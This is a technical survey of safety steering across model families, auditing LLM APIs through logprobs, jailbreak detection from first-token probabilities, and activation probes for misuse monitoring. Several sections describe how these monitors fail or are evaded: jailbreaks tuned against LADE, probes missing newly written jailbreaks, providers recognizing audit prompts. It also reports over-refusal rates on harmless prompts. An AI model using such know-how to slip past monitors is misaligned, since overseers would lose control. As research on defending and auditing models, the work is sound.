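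Hayase and colleagues first averaged the next-byte probabilities of three small models, Qwen3 1.7B, OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3.2 1B. The combination beat the three models' average score on all seven tasks. It beat the best single model on five tasks and trailed it by about one point on the other two. On a set of trivia questions, the combination scored 34.7% and the best single model scored 32.7%.

In a test of proxy-tuning across model families, the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B steered the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The steered model scored 76.6% on GSM8K, compared with 55.3% for Llama alone and 51.9% for the tuned OLMo model. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 59.5%, compared with 27.8% for Llama alone and 35.2% for the tuned OLMo model. Guessing among MMLU's four options would score about 25%, so much of Llama's gain there probably came from answering in the expected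 form, not from new knowledge. The experiment did not include a directly tuned Llama, so it does not show how close steering comes to direct tuning.

Even when the conversion to bytes is exact, steering by bytes gives different results from steering by tokens. In the three-token example, the first byte is either "S" or "W". The tuned small model gives "S" less probability than the untuned one because "Sure" has become unlikely, so steering at this byte also makes "Sorry" less likely. The offset favours "Sorry" over "Sure" only at the second byte. The final probabilities are 0.03 for "Sure", 0.61 for "Sorry" and 0.36 for "Well", compared with 0.04, 0.84 and 0.11 when steering by tokens. The harmful opening, "Sure", is about equally unlikely under both methods, but steering by bytes makes the refusal less likely and the neutral opening more likely.

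The method is also slow, because the model runs once per byte instead of once per token. Llama 3.1 8B took 13.7 seconds to write 512 bytes this way, compared with 2.85 seconds normally. Proxy-tuning adds two small models that must also run for every byte. The program matches the markers for the start and end of a text automatically, but an operator has to match other special tokens by hand. It does not support the tokenizers of Gemma or Kimi K2.

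### Steering only the opening

*ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applies cross-family steering to safety. Its overseer, the chat version of Qwen2.5 3B, steers models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including models specialized in medicine, finance and mathematics that readily comply with harmful requests.

At each step, the program takes the overseer's 50 most likely tokens, turns them into text and encodes them with the large model's tokenizer. If the result is a single token d, its new score is

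f(d) = α p_S(d) + (1 − α) p_L(d)

with α normally 0.5, and the program rescales the scores to sum to 1. This is an average, not an offset, so it needs no untuned small model. It also gives the overseer less power over any token that remains on the list. In the three-token example, averaging would leave "Sure" at 0.41. On the other hand, any token outside the overseer's top 50 drops out completely.

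The program usually steers only the first six tokens, because safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. It produces three alternative openings this way, lets the large model finish each answer alone, and has another copy of the small model choose the safest. This takes about five times as long as normal generation, or about twice as long with a single opening.

The table compares AlignBeam with methods that pass only text, all applied to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It gives the percentage of answers that contain one of 22 typical refusal phrases. Refusals are correct on the first two benchmarks and mistaken on the last two.

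| Method | AdvBench | HarmBench | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | JBB-Benign (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 15.6 | 10.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Fixed refusal as the opening | 97.7 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama Guard reads the request | 99.4 | 98.2 | 34.5 | 38.0 |
| Llama Guard reads the answer | 99.4 | 98.2 | 34.6 | 39.0 |
| AlignBeam | 94.4 | 79.6 | 22.3 | 26.0 |

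Llama Guard catches more harmful requests than AlignBeam but also blocks more harmless ones. The fixed opening, a sentence that begins "I cannot comply with that request", does about as well as AlignBeam without access to probabilities. Its error rate on harmless prompts is surprisingly low for a method that starts every answer with a refusal, so the error count probably leaves out the opening, which a user would still see.

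Counting refusal phrases also exaggerates AlignBeam's benefit, because the untuned model often wrote incoherent text that contained no refusal but was harmless. The share of answers that AdvBench's automated judge rated safe rose from 52.5% to 98.3%, a gain of 46 points, compared with 77 when counting phrases. The overseer's safety training accounts for only part of the gain in refusals, since an overseer without it still raised the AdvBench refusal rate to 69.4%.

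Steering the opening does little against requests that spread the harmful content over several sentences. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of such requests, the refusal rate rose only from 13.3% to 19.7%. When the program steered six tokens, the mathematical specialist began with a refusal but then gave the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues had to steer 20 tokens. Steering can also worsen a model that already has safety training. It lowered the share of WildJailbreak answers judged correct from 62.2% to 52.0% for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

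### When a safety-relevant token is missing

For the cross-family pairs, about 12% of the overseer's tokens had no single-token equivalent in the large model's vocabulary. How a program handles such tokens can determine whether the steering works. The table repeats the three-token proxy-tuning example with one token missing from the small model's vocabulary.

| Missing token | What the program does | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "Well" |
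|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Steers all three | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| "Sorry" | Excludes it | 0.27 | (excluded) | 0.73 |
| "Sure" | Keeps the large model's logit | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Excluding missing tokens, as CoSteer's first repair does, can remove the usual way to refuse. Keeping them without an offset can allow a harmful opening. A third option is to give a missing token's probability to its first piece, such as "S" for "Sorry". This keeps the refusal possible, but the next step has to steer the text away from "Sure", which also starts with "S".

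Chawla and colleagues compared the first and third options on the mathematical specialist, which refused 80.6% of AdvBench requests when the program dropped the missing tokens and 93.8% when it kept their first pieces. Its mathematical ability did not differ. The choice made no difference for the financial specialist, which is built on Llama 3. Before relying on such a method, an operator should check how the large model's tokenizer splits the overseer's usual refusals.

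### Access to the large model's probabilities

All these logit-level methods have to read the large model's next-token probabilities, choose a token, and make the model continue from it. Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, which returned only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written answer. They therefore used multiple-choice questions about recent news, where only the tokens for A, B, C and D mattered. This also avoided the vocabulary problem, even though the small models were versions of Llama 2, which has a different vocabulary from GPT-3.5. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, but the same set-up could not have steered an answer longer than one token.

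Nudging, a 2025 method by Fei, Razeghi and Singh, lets a small tuned model take over whenever the large model is uncertain about the next token. It measures that uncertainty from the large model's probabilities but never adds the two models' probabilities together, so they don't need a shared vocabulary. Chawla and colleagues argue that Nudging fails on specialist models that have lost their safety training, because it relies on the large model for some of the signal, but they leave it out of their main comparison. If the large model were confident throughout a harmful answer, the small model would never take over.

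Steering lets a provider update the overseer without retraining the large model. But only the program that generates the text applies the correction, so if the large model's weights are public, anyone can download them and run the model without the overseer.

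## Auditing a model through an API, with and without its probabilities

The steering methods in the last section have to choose the large model's next token, which few providers allow. Most outside auditors can only send prompts and read the replies. They may want to know whether a model still behaves as it did when someone tested it, whether it is the model the provider advertises, or how close it comes to complying with a harmful request. Sampled text can answer these questions in principle, because the model's probabilities determine how often each reply appears. But an auditor can need thousands of replies to learn what a few log probabilities (logprobs) would show.

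### One logprob or thousands of replies

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a prompt 50% of the time, and an altered version answers "yes" 52% of the time. If an auditor collects n replies from each, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

SE = √( (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / n ) ≈ √( 0.5 / n )

The two-point difference equals two standard errors when n is about 5,000. At that size, the auditor would detect the change only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to widen it. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 10,000 replies from each version. Larger differences need far fewer replies, because the required n is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. About 200 replies from each version are enough to tell 50% from 60%.

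If the API returns logprobs, the auditor reads −0.693 for the first version and −0.654 for the second. On a repeatable server, one reading from each would be enough to tell them apart. Real servers return slightly different logprobs for the same prompt, depending on what other requests they are processing and which chip runs the prompt. If the readings had a standard deviation of 0.05, the auditor would need about 13 from each version for the difference to reach two standard errors, or about 52 if the standard deviation were 0.1.

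This advantage applies to one-token answers. No single logprob shows how often a long answer turns harmful in its third paragraph, so the only practical way for the auditor to find out is to sample text.

### Has the model changed?

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use logprobs to monitor APIs for unannounced changes. Their program sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and records the logprobs of the most likely tokens. It does this ten times at the start and ten times later. If a_i and b_i are token i's average logprobs before and after, and K is the number of different tokens seen, the test statistic is

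S = (1/K) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

When a token is missing from one of the returned lists, the program assigns it the lowest logprob on that list, which is the highest value it could have had.

To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, the program shuffles the readings between before and after. Suppose one token has readings of −0.70, −0.69 and −0.71 before and −0.65, −0.66 and −0.64 after, so S is 0.05. Six readings can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and only the actual split and the same split with before and after swapped give an S that large. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, which is weak evidence of a change. With ten readings on each side there are 184,756 possible splits, so a real change can produce a much smaller p-value.

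Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, by fine-tuning for 1 to 512 steps, removing weights, or adding random noise. They compared their test with two that use only text. One scores the model on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, and the other, model equality testing, compares replies to 25 prompts.

| | Logprobs | Algebra questions | Model equality testing |
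|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a changed model scores higher on the test than an unchanged one | 91.5% | 87.8% | 67.0% |
| Smallest share of weights removed that the test reliably detects | 0.1% or less | 6% | 50% |
| Cost of hourly tests for a year, at GPT-4.1's prices | $0.14 | $332 | $146 |

The algebra questions do nearly as well overall, and the two confidence intervals overlap. But logprobs reveal smaller changes, down to a single step of fine-tuning, for less than a thousandth of the cost.

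All three tests had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. A provider that used a short LoRA run to change how a model handles certain requests might therefore escape notice.

The researchers also monitored 189 endpoints, each a model as served by one provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and 34 of these affected open-weight models. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. The threshold for flagging a change was high, at 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, but nobody outside the companies could confirm the results. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply.

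In one case at the provider Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues suspect a superficial change to the tokenizer. A classifier that reads token ids, such as Qwen3Guard-Stream, could malfunction after such a change even though the model's weights are the same.

The auditor can't tell from an alarm what changed, and new server software can set it off as easily as a new model. The test also misses changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner. A provider could recognize the monitoring prompt and answer it from stored results, or make the test more expensive, for example by requiring a minimum number of output tokens. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to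 many providers, but not when they used OpenAI's own API.

### Choosing prompts that magnify a change

A well-chosen prompt can make text almost as informative as logprobs. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied for first place. If the logits of two tokens differ by g and the temperature is T, the probability of the first token is

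p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

At a temperature of 1, a rise in g from 0 to 0.08 moves the probability from 50% to 52%. At a temperature of 0.01, the same rise moves it from 50% to 99.97%. Detecting the change would take 5,000 replies at the higher temperature but only about ten at the lower one, since a model with two equally likely replies gives the same one ten times in a row only once in 512 attempts. But when one token has a clear lead, a low temperature hides small changes, because the model gives the same reply before and after.

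The auditor can find near ties without access to probabilities by sending many random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce different replies. On most of the commercial APIs tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Chauvin and colleagues report that the method is about as accurate as using logprobs and costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

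The method works only if the API applies the temperature the user sets. One user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* suspected that OpenAI's API accepts a temperature setting for GPT-5.1 and later models but may not apply it. If so, the low-temperature trick would not work on those models.

### Is it the advertised model?

Monitoring compares an API's current behavior with its past behavior, so it cannot detect that a provider has served a cheaper model from the first day. To detect that, an auditor needs a trusted copy of the advertised model to compare with the API. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to do this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* Their main example of a substitute was a quantized version of the advertised model, which stores each weight with less precision to save memory.

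Output text alone was enough to identify large substitutions. Classifiers trained in earlier work told different models apart with about 98% accuracy and distinguished larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80%. But when such classifiers had to tell four models from their quantized copies, they were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model for its name revealed the model family at most, and a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often changed the answer.

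Benchmark scores were also a poor way to detect a substituted model. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, and its quantized copy scored 77.84%. Scores varied by about 0.15 points from run to run, so an auditor would need two runs on each model for the gap to reach two standard errors. Quantizing Llama 3 8B made a larger difference, lowering its MATH score from 20.4% to 15.2%. But a provider that does not disclose its temperature setting can blame a low score on the temperature. A provider can also recognize benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

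Model equality testing sometimes detected quantized copies of 70-billion-parameter models, but it detected those of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It also failed on the large models when only a fifth of the replies came from the quantized copy. The earlier arithmetic explains why. Mixing in four genuine replies for each substituted one makes the difference five times smaller, so the auditor needs about 25 times as many samples.

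Cai and colleagues consider logprobs the strongest evidence available from software, but they found that even an honest provider's logprobs will not exactly match the auditor's. The same model returned different logprobs on different chips and in different serving programs. Even when Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B always chose the most likely token, the text from commercial APIs did not exactly match the text from the researchers' own copies on any of 100 prompts. An auditor therefore has to know how much variation is normal before treating a difference as evidence of substitution. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for a closed model because only the provider has the weights.

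Newer text-only tests address some of these problems. *API-TAIL* (2026) estimates the API's temperature from the replies before testing them, so an undisclosed temperature matters less. It also uses one reply to each of many ordinary prompts, which should be harder for a provider to recognize as a test.

*Betting against the simulator* (2026) uses prompts that ask for random output, such as a colour or six coin flips, and compares the API's replies with those of a local copy. In one scenario, the API exaggerated the advertised model's preferences, so that the most common colour rose from 23% to 44% of replies. One version of the test never detected this, because the researchers had tuned it to a different substitute and the replies still resembled the advertised model more than that substitute. Counting colours would reveal the change after about 40 replies from each side.

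A provider can also prove which model it runs without revealing any probabilities. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed environment and certify the code and weights inside it. In Cai and colleagues' test with Llama 3 8B, the sealed environment reduced tokens per second by 15% for a single request but by less than 3% for 64 simultaneous requests. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to agree to the arrangement.

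### Reading safety signals from the first token

An auditor can know which model an API serves without knowing how safe it is. If a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure", the text does not show whether "Sorry" had a probability of 40% or close to zero. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang et al., 2026) presents LADE, a method that uses these hidden alternatives to recognize harmful requests before the model answers.

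LADE starts from one reference model, the chat version of Llama 3 8B. The researchers gave it 253 harmful requests and 249 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous, and recorded the probability of every possible first token. For each token v, they compared its average probability after harmful requests, μ_h(v), with its average after harmless ones, μ_b(v):

Δ(v) = |μ_h(v) − μ_b(v)|

LADE kept the 500 tokens with the largest differences, leaving out punctuation and special tokens. Obvious refusal words alone classified 71% of requests correctly for Qwen2 7B, and adding LADE's tokens raised this to 97%.

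To apply the list to another model, a program converts each token to text and encodes it with the new model's tokenizer. If this produces several tokens, the program keeps the first one that isn't just a space. If the new tokenizer splits "Sorry" into "S" and "orry", as in the steering example, LADE reads only "S", which doesn't distinguish a refusal from "Sure".

Two tokens on the list can also map to the same token, as "danger" and "dangerous" do in an example from Lee and colleagues. To avoid counting the shared token twice at full strength, LADE assigns its full probability to whichever original token had the higher average probability after harmless requests, and a reduced share to the other. If the averages were 0.0020 and 0.0005 and the shared token now has a probability of 0.04, the two entries become 0.04 and 0.01. On average, 19.5% of the 500 tokens map to the same token as another.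 The median weight of the reduced entries is only 0.015, so most of them contribute almost nothing.

The 500 entries, rescaled to sum to 1, form a vector x(q) for each new request q. LADE compares it with the vectors x_j of known harmful requests, which the new model has also processed, and averages the distances to the five nearest:

d(q) = (1/5) Σ_j ‖x(q) − x_j‖

LADE blocks the request if d(q) is below a threshold, set so that about 90% of the known harmful requests fall below it. Only the list of tokens carries over from the reference model, so anyone using LADE has to run the harmful examples through each new model.

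Jailbreak prompts disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safety training. The table shows the percentage of 304 such prompts that still produced a harmful answer. The last column shows the percentage of 1,000 harmless health questions that LADE blocked.

| Model | Harmful answers without LADE | Harmful answers with LADE | Health questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11 | 4 | 3.1 |
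| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 34 | 3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 78 | 26 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 60 | 4 | 12.8 |

When Lee and colleagues used each of the six models as the reference for all six, accuracy averaged 96.6%. Without the rules for split and shared tokens, the average was 89.3%, and some transfers to Llama 2 fell to about 40%. The rule for split tokens alone raised the average to 96.5%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the 90% setting after it performed best on the benchmarks. Setting it to 88% or 93% lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points.

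LADE was also more accurate than WildGuard, a separate safety classifier (96.9% versus 94.7%). But Llama 3 8B was both the reference and the tested model in this comparison, so it did not test the tokenizer map.

The map contributed to LADE's worst failure. One type of jailbreak got harmful answers from Gemma on 42 of 50 prompts, and LADE reduced this only to 41. These prompts shifted Gemma's probability towards a token that several tokens on the list shared. The known harmful requests rarely produced that token, so the jailbreaks looked unlike anything in the reference set. Removing the affected tokens helped only slightly.

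An outside auditor could use LADE with the probabilities of only the most likely first tokens. With the top 20, it made the same decision as with the full vocabulary on 6,998 of 6,999 requests, and with the top five it lost only a quarter of a percentage point in accuracy. But an attacker who knew how LADE worked and tuned prompts against it got 26 of 50 past it. LADE also depends on the model's safety training, with an accuracy of 94% on the chat version of Gemma 7B and 68% on the base version. A drop in accuracy after an update might therefore be a sign that safety training has weakened, though this would need testing.

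### Which providers return logprobs

In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how untrusted text in a prompt changes the probability that an AI agent will take a particular action. On open models, they could compute the probability of any action they specified, but closed APIs returned logprobs only for tokens that the model itself wrote, if they returned any at all.

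The researchers therefore asked the closed models whether a proposed action was justified, and compared the logprobs of "yes" and "no". GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini returned usable values, but the other closed endpoints they tried either rejected the request or answered without usable logprobs. This substitute test agreed with the main audit only on GPT-4o mini. Removing the untrusted text changed that model's score by an average of 3.69 where the main audit had found a strong influence and 2.98 where it had found a weak one. For GPT-4o, the averages were 1.41 and 1.45.

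OpenAI's newer models return logprobs only under certain conditions. A developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return them when reasoning is switched off, but not when the answer has to follow a fixed data format. Some later models do not let customers switch reasoning off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning levels from low to max, and OpenAI's *Model guidance* rules out "none" for GPT-6.1 Sol. The smaller GPT-6.1 Terra does accept "none", according to OpenAI's *GPT 6 Astra* guide. If logprobs are still unavailable with reasoning on, Terra may return them, but Astra and Sol will not.

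Google's support for logprobs appears to have shrunk. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that logprobs stopped working overnight for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In the same thread, one user complains that they also stopped working on Gemini 2.5, but another found that they still worked on 2.5 Flash. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that Google's newer API has no setting for them.

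For other providers, the available evidence is from 2025, so their current policies may differ.

| Provider | Logprobs returned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Top 8 | Chauvin and colleagues' test, 2025 |
| Azure, Fireworks | Top 5 | Chauvin and colleagues' test, 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Top 20 | Cai and colleagues' survey, March 2025 |
| Together.ai, Cohere | One token | Cai and colleagues' survey, March 2025 |
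| Anthropic, Mistral, AWS Bedrock | None | Cai and colleagues' survey, March 2025 |

Of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach in 2025, 164 (23%) returned logprobs. Access can also expand. The March 2025 survey lists Nebius as returning no logprobs, but Chauvin and colleagues tracked them on 36 Nebius endpoints later that year.

### Why providers withhold them

In the error messages that users quote, OpenAI and Google say only that the models do not support logprobs. The most likely reason for withholding them is to make the models harder to copy. According to Cai and colleagues, several large providers removed or restricted a setting that let customers raise or lower individual logits, after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full set of logits. The same researchers worked out a model's final layer and the width of its internal vectors, and a separate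 team showed that logprobs can reveal the prompt behind an output. A competitor could also use logprobs to distill a model.

These concerns matter little for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights. Chauvin and colleagues urge users to demand logprobs for these models in particular, and most of the changes they found were in open-weight models. A provider of a closed model could return logprobs for only the first output token and cap the number of requests. That would be enough for both methods, since tracking changes takes one token of output from a fixed prompt and LADE needs only a few alternatives for the first token. It would also give a competitor much less to copy.

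A provider could also reserve logprobs for approved auditors. But it would then know which requests came from them, and could send those to the genuine model while giving other customers a substitute. Auditors would have to check that the text they receive matches what ordinary accounts get, which would again require many samples.

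## Moving activation probes and steering vectors between models

A provider that withholds logprobs from outside auditors can still inspect everything its own model computes. One method that takes little extra compute is a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in activations the model has already computed. But a probe works only on the network it was trained for, so a developer that releases a new model has to convert the old probes or train new ones. The same is true of steering vectors, which an operator adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

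### Probes in production

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since used their findings to add misuse probes to its Gemini products. The simplest probe they tested takes the vector x_j at each of the n tokens from a middle layer, multiplies it by a learned vector w, and averages the results:

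score = (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j

Averaging token scores fails on long inputs because harmless text dilutes a short harmful request. If 20 harmful tokens score 5 each and 980 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.88, which looks harmless. The probe the researchers selected computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest, which would be 5 here. They trained it only on short inputs because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

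The table compares these probes with Gemini models that read the text. The overall error is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary requests count most. The other columns show the percentage of attacks missed.

| Classifier | Overall error | Attacks in very long inputs | Known jailbreaks | Newly written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 33.9 |
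| Selected probe | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.7 | 55.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 |
| Averaging probe | 6.2 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 |

The selected probe performs nearly as well as Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it misses twice as many newly written jailbreaks as Flash. Letting Flash decide the 8% of requests on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either classifier alone. Combining the two this way can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error are wide, and the benefit depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes, which a later section discusses.

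*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that also monitors the model's answers. The researchers' company, Reflection AI, built the probe, which has about 350,000 parameters, for its 501-billion-parameter model Beam. At each token, the probe takes the 5,120 numbers that enter one of Beam's layers, compresses them to 64, and uses those to update a running memory of 128 numbers. It then computes a harm score from this memory. The score can rise during a harmful request, fall while the model refuses, and rise again if the model later complies.

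The researchers trained the probe on more than a million labelled passages from sessions in which AI agents used tools. They compared it with Kimi K3, an open-weight language model that read the text. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most about 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set.

| Percentage flagged | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages | 93.1 | 72.7 |
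| Harmless passages | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Sessions containing harm | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Harmless sessions | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Isolated harmful requests | 78.7 | 75.5 |
| Isolated harmless requests | 5.7 | 2.9 |

The probe outperforms Kimi K3 mainly at locating the harmful passage, since the two do almost equally well on whole sessions. The probe also flags more harmless passages, but it still does better when both monitors have the same false-alarm rate. Part of this lead may come from the labels, because a language model labelled the training and test passages using the same elaborate procedure. The probe could learn that model's labelling patterns, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per passage. On isolated requests, text classifiers did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare.

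With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6% when it ran on an extra GPU and by 4.8% when it shared one with Beam. Sharing a GPU also raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. In a replay of recorded attacks, the proportion that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

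### Why a new model needs new probes

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the vector it reads. The same position in that vector means different things in separately trained networks, so weights learned on one model do not fit another model's vectors.

A probe can fail even on the same model if the model runs in different software. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which describes an open-source tool for running probes, gives an example from vLLM, where a layer of a Llama model returns two sets of vectors that must be added to get the activations most probes expect. A program that reads only the first set gives the probe the output of one component of the layer, without any warning.

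Training a probe for a new model does not require new labels, because the labels describe the text rather than the activations. Some of the sessions Alfano and colleagues trained on were written by other models, and they ran that text through Beam. For a new model, they would have to run the 2.1 billion training tokens through it and train another small classifier. Converting an old probe would be most useful to someone who needs a probe as soon as the new model is available, or who doesn't have the labelled text, perhaps because it contains private conversations. A probe covers only the concept it was trained on, unlike the models in the next section, which describe activations in words.

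### Two rules for moving a direction

Many probes and all steering vectors are single directions in a model's activation space. Let h_A and h_B be the vectors that models A and B compute for the same text. Suppose that two linear maps approximately convert each into the other:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

h_A ≈ N h_B + c

M and N are matrices, and b and c are fixed vectors. A developer can fit both maps on neutral text, such as encyclopedia sentences, without labels for the concept of interest.

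A steering vector v moves model A from h_A to h_A + v. The corresponding movement in B is the difference between the two states after mapping:

(M(h_A + v) + b) − (M h_A + b) = M v

So a steering vector goes forward through the map from A to B.

A probe w gives A's vector the score w · h_A. To get the same score from B's vector, substitute the second map:

w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · c

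The probe for B is therefore Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of N (N with its rows and columns swapped). The last term, w · c, shifts all scores by the same amount, so it does not change which texts score highest, but a developer who leaves it out has to set a new threshold.

The rules differ because a steering vector changes the activations, while a probe measures them. Suppose B stores the same two numbers as A, except that the first is ten times as large. The steering vector (1, 1) has to become (10, 1) to have the same effect. A probe that adds the two numbers has to become (0.1, 1) to give the same result. Moving the probe by the steering rule would turn it into (10, 1), which gives A's first number a hundred times the weight of the second. The two rules give the same result if the map only rotates the vectors.

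### Pairing vectors when tokens do not line up

To fit the maps, a developer needs pairs of vectors that represent the same text. If the models use different tokenizers, the two vectors in a pair may be at different token positions. The simplest solution is to use only the last token of each text, because at that point both models have read all of it.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, paired vectors this way for 12,800 texts: 6,400 full Wikipedia sentences and the first half of each. Because this is a small number of pairs for a matrix with millions of entries, they used ridge regression, which penalizes large entries so that the map is less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample. A program could get more pairs by using the other token boundaries that both tokenizers share. The layers need pairing too, and Sadeghi and Becker took one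 from each model at about 44% of its depth.

If two models have the same tokenizer, their activations can be paired at every token. A linear map between them can also be fitted without running either model on any text, as Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) showed in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*. They used the matrix that produces a model's logits, which contains one vector for each vocabulary token. They fitted the map between two models' vectors for the same 100,000 tokens, then used it to move steering vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 to the 8-billion-parameter version. This method needs a shared vocabulary, so it would not work directly between Llama and Qwen.

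### Reading transfers better than steering

Sadeghi and Becker moved probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment in both directions between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They tested truthfulness with true and false answers to questions, and sentiment with positive and negative reviews.

They first examined whether the same direction is best for both purposes within one model. The usual steering vector is the mean difference, which is the average vector for texts with the concept, μ₁, minus the average for texts without it, μ₀. A good probe also accounts for how much the vectors vary for other reasons:

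w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix within the two groups, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how strongly the correction applies. Suppose the concept raises one number by 2 and another by 1, so the mean difference is (2, 1). Within each group, the first number has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. With λ near zero, the probe is proportional to (0.02, 1), which gives almost no weight to the noisy first number.

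The researchers measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The best probes reached 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached 0.60 to 0.89 when used as a probe. As a steering vector for truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. To keep side effects equal in this comparison, the researchers required each vector to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

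For the transfer test, they therefore used the probe rule to move the best probe and the steering rule to move the mean difference. The first number in each table cell is how far the moved probe's AUROC exceeds 0.5, as a percentage of the same margin for the receiving model's own probe. The second is the moved steering vector's effect as a percentage of the effect of the receiving model's own vector.

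| From → to | Truthfulness: probe / steering | Sentiment: probe / steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81 / 64 | 89 / 93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 89 / 44 | 86 / 72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 83 / 54 | 91 / 65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88 / 53 | 91 / 70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 91 / 62 | 91 / 70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89 / 69 | 91 / 81 |

The probes kept 81% to 91% in all twelve cases, and the steering vectors kept less than the probes in eleven of them. When the researchers moved probes into Gemma by the steering rule instead, the probes kept between −10% and 17%, where a negative value means worse than guessing. Steering vectors were less effective in all twelve cases when moved by the probe rule.

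Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to call a concept strongly shared if at least 80% survived the transfer and weakly shared if less than 50% did. By these criteria, two of the twelve cases show strong sharing for both the probe and steering, and one shows strong sharing for the probe but weak sharing for steering. The other nine are inconclusive because steering kept between 50% and 80%. The twelve cases also involve only three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects several cases.

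Part of the gap between probes and steering arises because a probe near the maximum AUROC can lose much of its ability to separate the two groups while its AUROC falls only a little. On a scale that measures separation directly, the moved probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation and beat steering in nine cases, compared with eleven with AUROC. The maps may explain some of the steering loss, because they accounted for 48% to 70% of the variance in the receiving model's vectors on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts used to test the concepts.

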